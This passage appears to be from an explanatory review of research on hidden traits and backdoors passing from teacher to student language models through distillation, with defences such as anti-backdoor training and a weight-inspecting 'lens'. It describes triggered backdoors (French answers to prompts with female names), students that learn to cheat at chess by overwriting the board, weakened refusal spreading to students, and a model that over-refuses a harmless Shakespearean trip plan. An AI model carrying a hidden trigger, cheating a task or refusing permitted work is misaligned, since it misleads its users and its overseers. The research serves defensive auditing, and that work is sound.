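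| Training images | Trigger | Backdoor success: without ABD | With ABD | Accuracy: without ABD | With ABD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Watermark | 93.9% | 22.5% | 82.7% | 78.2% |
| Generator | Grid | 96.9% | 0.7% | 71.9% | 68.3% |
| CMI | Watermark | 99.0% | 8.0% | 89.1% | 79.8% |
| CMI | Square | 95.9% | 6.0% | 88.3% | 83.2% |
| Patches | Watermark | 100% | 21.8% | 82.3% | 62.3% |
| Patches | Grid | 99.6% | 14.5% | 79.8% | 78.2% |

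ABD removed most of each backdoor but rarely all of it, and in one case it lowered the student's accuracy by 20 points. Neither step is reliable alone. In a test with unselected scrambled copies, the first step alone left the watermark backdoor at 57.0%, and the second alone left the grid backdoor at 76.2%. The full method checks each scrambled copy on synthetic images before using it. A language model would need a different defence, because a trigger in text can be an ordinary word rather than a small change to a continuous input.

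### A backdoor in lists of numbers

*Beyond Owls* shows that distilling only on ordinary, trigger-free inputs fails as a rule for language models, although the clean images in that study seem to support it. The teacher was a Qwen3.5-9B model fine-tuned to answer in French whenever the prompt mentioned a female name. It continued lists of numbers, and students that started as the original model learned to match its probabilities on them. The loss covered only the 29 tokens that occur in such lists, which excluded any French words.

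The three students answered in French on an average of 23.5% of prompts with a female name, compared with 95.5% for the teachers. The students never did so on prompts with a male name or no name. When the prompt used a female name the teachers had never trained on, the students still answered in French 20.2% of the time.

Shared starting weights probably explain the difference from the image study. The students in that study were narrower than their teachers, so they couldn't have started from the same weights, and the local argument for subliminal learning didn't apply to them. The medical company's model shares its starting weights with the original chat model, which makes a repair more likely to work but also makes a hidden backdoor easier to pass on.

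The effect was fragile, however. Individual students' success rates ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%. The main experiment trained LoRA adapters only in the attention layers, and when adapters covered the MLP layers too, the rate never exceeded 1.0%. The researchers had also kept only the half of the number lists most characteristic of the teacher. A student trained on the teacher's written lists, without its probabilities, needed 50 times as much data, peaked at 17.0% and ended training at 8.5%.

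A real repair wouldn't use number lists, though. Medical questions often mention women by name, and the teacher's answers would then openly show the backdoor behavior. An inspector would notice a sudden answer in French but might miss a slightly worse recommendation.

### Skills and cheating

*Beyond Owls* also tested whether a student can pick up a skill. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, after removing any that mentioned letters or spelling. A student trained on those answers as plain text improved at counting from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%. The student reached 59.8% when LoRA was restricted to the attention layers in both models.

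None of this transferred to a different base model. Nemotron-3-Nano scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on the control answers, although direct training on the task raised its score to 80.9%. Tang and colleagues found that transfer between different models was usually weak, so an unrelated teacher is less likely to pass on hidden traits.

The student could already count letters, though weakly. To test a new skill, the researchers trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a function that no training text could contain. The best student explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. With two other random networks, the students did slightly worse than the formula. When the student trained only on the teacher's text, it learned the correct answer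 format of four whole numbers, but its predictions were useless.

The experiment closest to misalignment used a chess game that the model could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board. The researchers steered a teacher towards cheating and trained students to match its probabilities on number lists. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students whose teacher was unsteered or steered in a random direction did so in at most 7.3% of games. König and colleagues' experiment with weakened refusal had no such control.

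### A threshold in Llama 2

König and colleagues interpret their results as showing that refusal drops sharply past a threshold in Llama-2 but declines gradually in Qwen2.5. They suggest that Llama's stronger alignment resists the teacher's signal up to that threshold but not beyond it.

Chance can't explain the jump, because just after it the 95% confidence interval for the Llama student's attack success rate was 17.5% to 34.3%, well above the control student's 0.6% to 7.0%. But the teacher's rate rose from 45% to 94% in the same step, and König and colleagues tested nothing in between. A student whose teacher had a 70% rate might have lost much of its refusal or almost none, so we can't tell from these data how sharp the threshold is. The gradual pattern in Qwen also depends partly on small differences at the weaker settings.

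The result just below the jump is more useful to a company that repairs models. There, a Llama student answered only 5% of harmful requests, although its teacher answered 45%. A student's good safety score is therefore no evidence that its teacher is safe, and a second student of the same teacher, from another model family, could turn out much worse.

### From numbers to pictures

Hidden traits can also affect kinds of output that never appeared in training. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads both text and images. They instructed each teacher to love one of 35 things, such as cats, the colour teal or stained glass, and trained each student on 100,000 number lists.

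They then measured how far a student's internal representation of unrelated pictures had moved towards its representation of pictures of the trait, with 100% being the whole distance between the two. For animals and colours the average shift was 5.4%, and 53 of 56 students moved in the expected direction. Students of a teacher with no special instruction hardly moved (−0.1%).

The same model serves as the text encoder of Qwen-Image, an image generator. When Amjith and colleagues replaced the encoder with a cat student, the share of cats in pictures of "My favorite cute creature." rose by 8.9 percentage points. Colours and art styles hardly changed. The researchers attribute this to the student adding roughly the same small vector to every token, which is enough to influence the choice of animal, whereas the colour of a dress depends mainly on the single token "dress".

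Cat students trained with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA also mentioned cats more often. This counts against Nief and colleagues' view that the effect depends on LoRA.

Students tended to inherit the subject more reliably than the teacher's attitude to it. When the teacher hated cats, its students still named the cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. If refusal worked the same way, a teacher that is wary of poisons might make its student more interested in poisons without making it more careful. Nobody has tested this, and the experiments with weakened refusal suggest that a teacher's general tendency to comply does make its students more compliant. The possibility is still a reason to measure harmful answers after a repair rather than infer safety from a change in how the student talks about the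 subject.

### Refusal before safety training

Refusal, like unwanted traits, can spread by accident. Post-training supplies most of a chat model's refusal, but some base models already refuse harmful requests. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three base models on requests from BeaverTails. Llama-3-8B refused 48.0%, Qwen-2.5-7B 35.2% and Mistral-7B 15.6%.

They also searched each model for a small group of MLP neurons that could produce refusals without the others, and found groups containing less than 1% of the candidates. The models refused every harmful request when all other MLP neurons were switched off, and none when only the group was switched off. On HarmBench, switching off the group in Llama raised the attack success rate from 48.4% to 91.2%, much more than switching off the same number of random neurons did.

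These results show that the neurons matter, but not that they form a specific mechanism for recognising harm. The search favoured groups that produced refusal on their own and whose removal produced compliance, so the near-perfect scores partly reflect the selection criteria. A group that made the model refuse everything would also score 100% on harmful requests. When Yu and colleagues repeated the search on one model, the groups overlapped by only 26% on average.

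One explanation for early refusal is that pretraining data now contains a lot of chatbot text, including refusals, which base models learn to continue. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) provide the best circumstantial evidence in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They wrote the first words of the reply for Olmo-3-7B, a base model with public training data. When the reply began with "I'm sorry", the model refused both harmful and harmless requests, and its internal states became more similar to those produced by refusal text from its training data.

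Small changes to the opening of a reply had a large effect on how often responses to unsafe requests were harmful. The rate was 0.2% when the reply began with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", and 42.4% with different punctuation and spacing around the same word.

Wang and colleagues showed that training text causes such associations for reasoning. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout part of the training data and retrained the model. When replies started with "Chicken", the retrained model's accuracy on maths problems was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for the model trained on the unedited data. They made no such edit for refusal. Removing chatbot refusals from the same data and retraining would directly test the explanation.

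Other evidence suggests that chatbot text isn't the only cause. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) searched the Pile, an older pretraining dataset of 383 billion tokens, and did not find the phrase "as an AI language model". Yet some base models trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release also refuse harmful requests, often bluntly or by claiming not to understand. A model can also learn to refuse from ordinary writing in which people decline requests.

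Not all recent base models refuse harmful requests. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that an OLMo base model refused few of 60 harmful prompts, while every version from supervised fine-tuning onwards refused nearly all of them. Models, prompts and formats differ between these studies, so a company should measure how often its own base model refuses.

Developers can put refusal into pretraining data on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added written reflections on safety to the pretraining text, which lowered a base model's attack success rate from 9.89% to 2.92%, or to 1.01% in another version. The same paper found that SafeLM, the model from *Safety Pretraining*, refused to plan a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style on the grounds that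 the style was inappropriate. So over-refusal can come from pretraining text as well as from transplanted weights.

The effects can also appear late. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) continued the pretraining of Pythia-1B on 500 million tokens of either web text or safety text, then gave both versions identical post-training. The version trained on safety text lost less refusal during the later stages, while over-refusal was nearly the same (37.7% against 37.8%).

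Early refusal makes transfer harder to measure. Suppose the company builds its new assistant on a base model that refuses 48% of harmful requests, and after distillation the assistant refuses 60%. The teacher accounts for at most 12 percentage points of that, and perhaps none, because training on any helpful conversations might bring out refusal that the base model already had.

Refusal already present in a base model also affects safety vectors. If that base model is the "unaligned" model in the subtraction, the refusal common to both models cancels out, so adding the vector won't restore that part if fine-tuning has damaged it. This is another reason to build the vector as Bhardwaj and colleagues did, by subtracting a counterpart that further training has made harmful.

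### Checking the teacher and the student

Reading the training text can still reveal openly bad answers and private data that an aligned model has reproduced in its synthetic prompts. But clean text doesn't show that the student is clean, so the company also has to check where the teacher came from and how the student behaves.

For the medical model, the original chat model is a fairly safe teacher. Any backdoor in it was in the company's model at the start, so the main risk is that distillation strengthens one that medical fine-tuning had weakened. A stranger's "safer" version of the same chat model is riskier. It shares the starting weights, so it could pass on a backdoor the company's model never had. The company should at least download the teacher from its original publisher and confirm that the files match the published ones.

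The company can check the student's behaviour by comparing it with a control copy trained on the same prompts with answers from a trusted source. This would reveal a broad loss of refusal, but it could easily miss a backdoor. A student that answers in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name has about a 7% chance of giving no French answers in a test of ten such prompts, since $0.765^{10} \approx 0.07$. If the trigger is a rare string of characters, the test probably won't include it.

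A newer kind of test examines the student's weights. Amjith and colleagues' *weight lens* takes the LoRA update $\Delta W_m$ of each matrix $m$ that writes to the residual stream and gives every candidate word $w$ a score:

$$s(w) = \sum_m \big\lVert \hat\tau_w^{\top} \Delta W_m \big\rVert^2.$$

The vector $\hat\tau_w$ is the direction that represents the word inside the original model. Suppose there is one matrix with two outputs, "owl" lies along the first and "teal" along the second, and the update is

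$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Then "owl" scores 9 and "teal" scores 1, so the lens outputs "owl". It works without the training data or any answers from the student.

Among 12,688 English words, the lens ranked the hidden trait first for 24 of 30 animal and colour students and in the top ten for all of them. When it narrowly missed for a cat student, the top word was usually "kitten". The lens also did better than questioning the students. Among 30 possible answers, it ranked the right one first for 25 students, while the students' own answer probabilities did so for at most 17. Amjith and colleagues could also tell whether a student had a hidden trait by comparing its scores with those of ten students that had none. Over the English words, this comparison separated the two groups perfectly.

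The lens worked less well when the teacher hated its subject. The top words were negative, such as "coward" and "stressful", and the subject had a median rank of 1,033. Removing the highest-scoring words one at a time eventually uncovered the subject for 10 of 19 students.

All the traits in these tests were simple concepts that came from an instruction. A real repair deliberately changes many things, and a backdoor may not correspond to any one word. The score also squares the update, so reversing every weight change leaves it the same, and a high score for "refuse" would not show whether refusal had become stronger or weaker. The lens may be more useful to the company for comparing two repairs. It could repair one copy of its model with the teacher it doubts and another with the original chat model, on the same prompts, and look for words that score much higher in the first.
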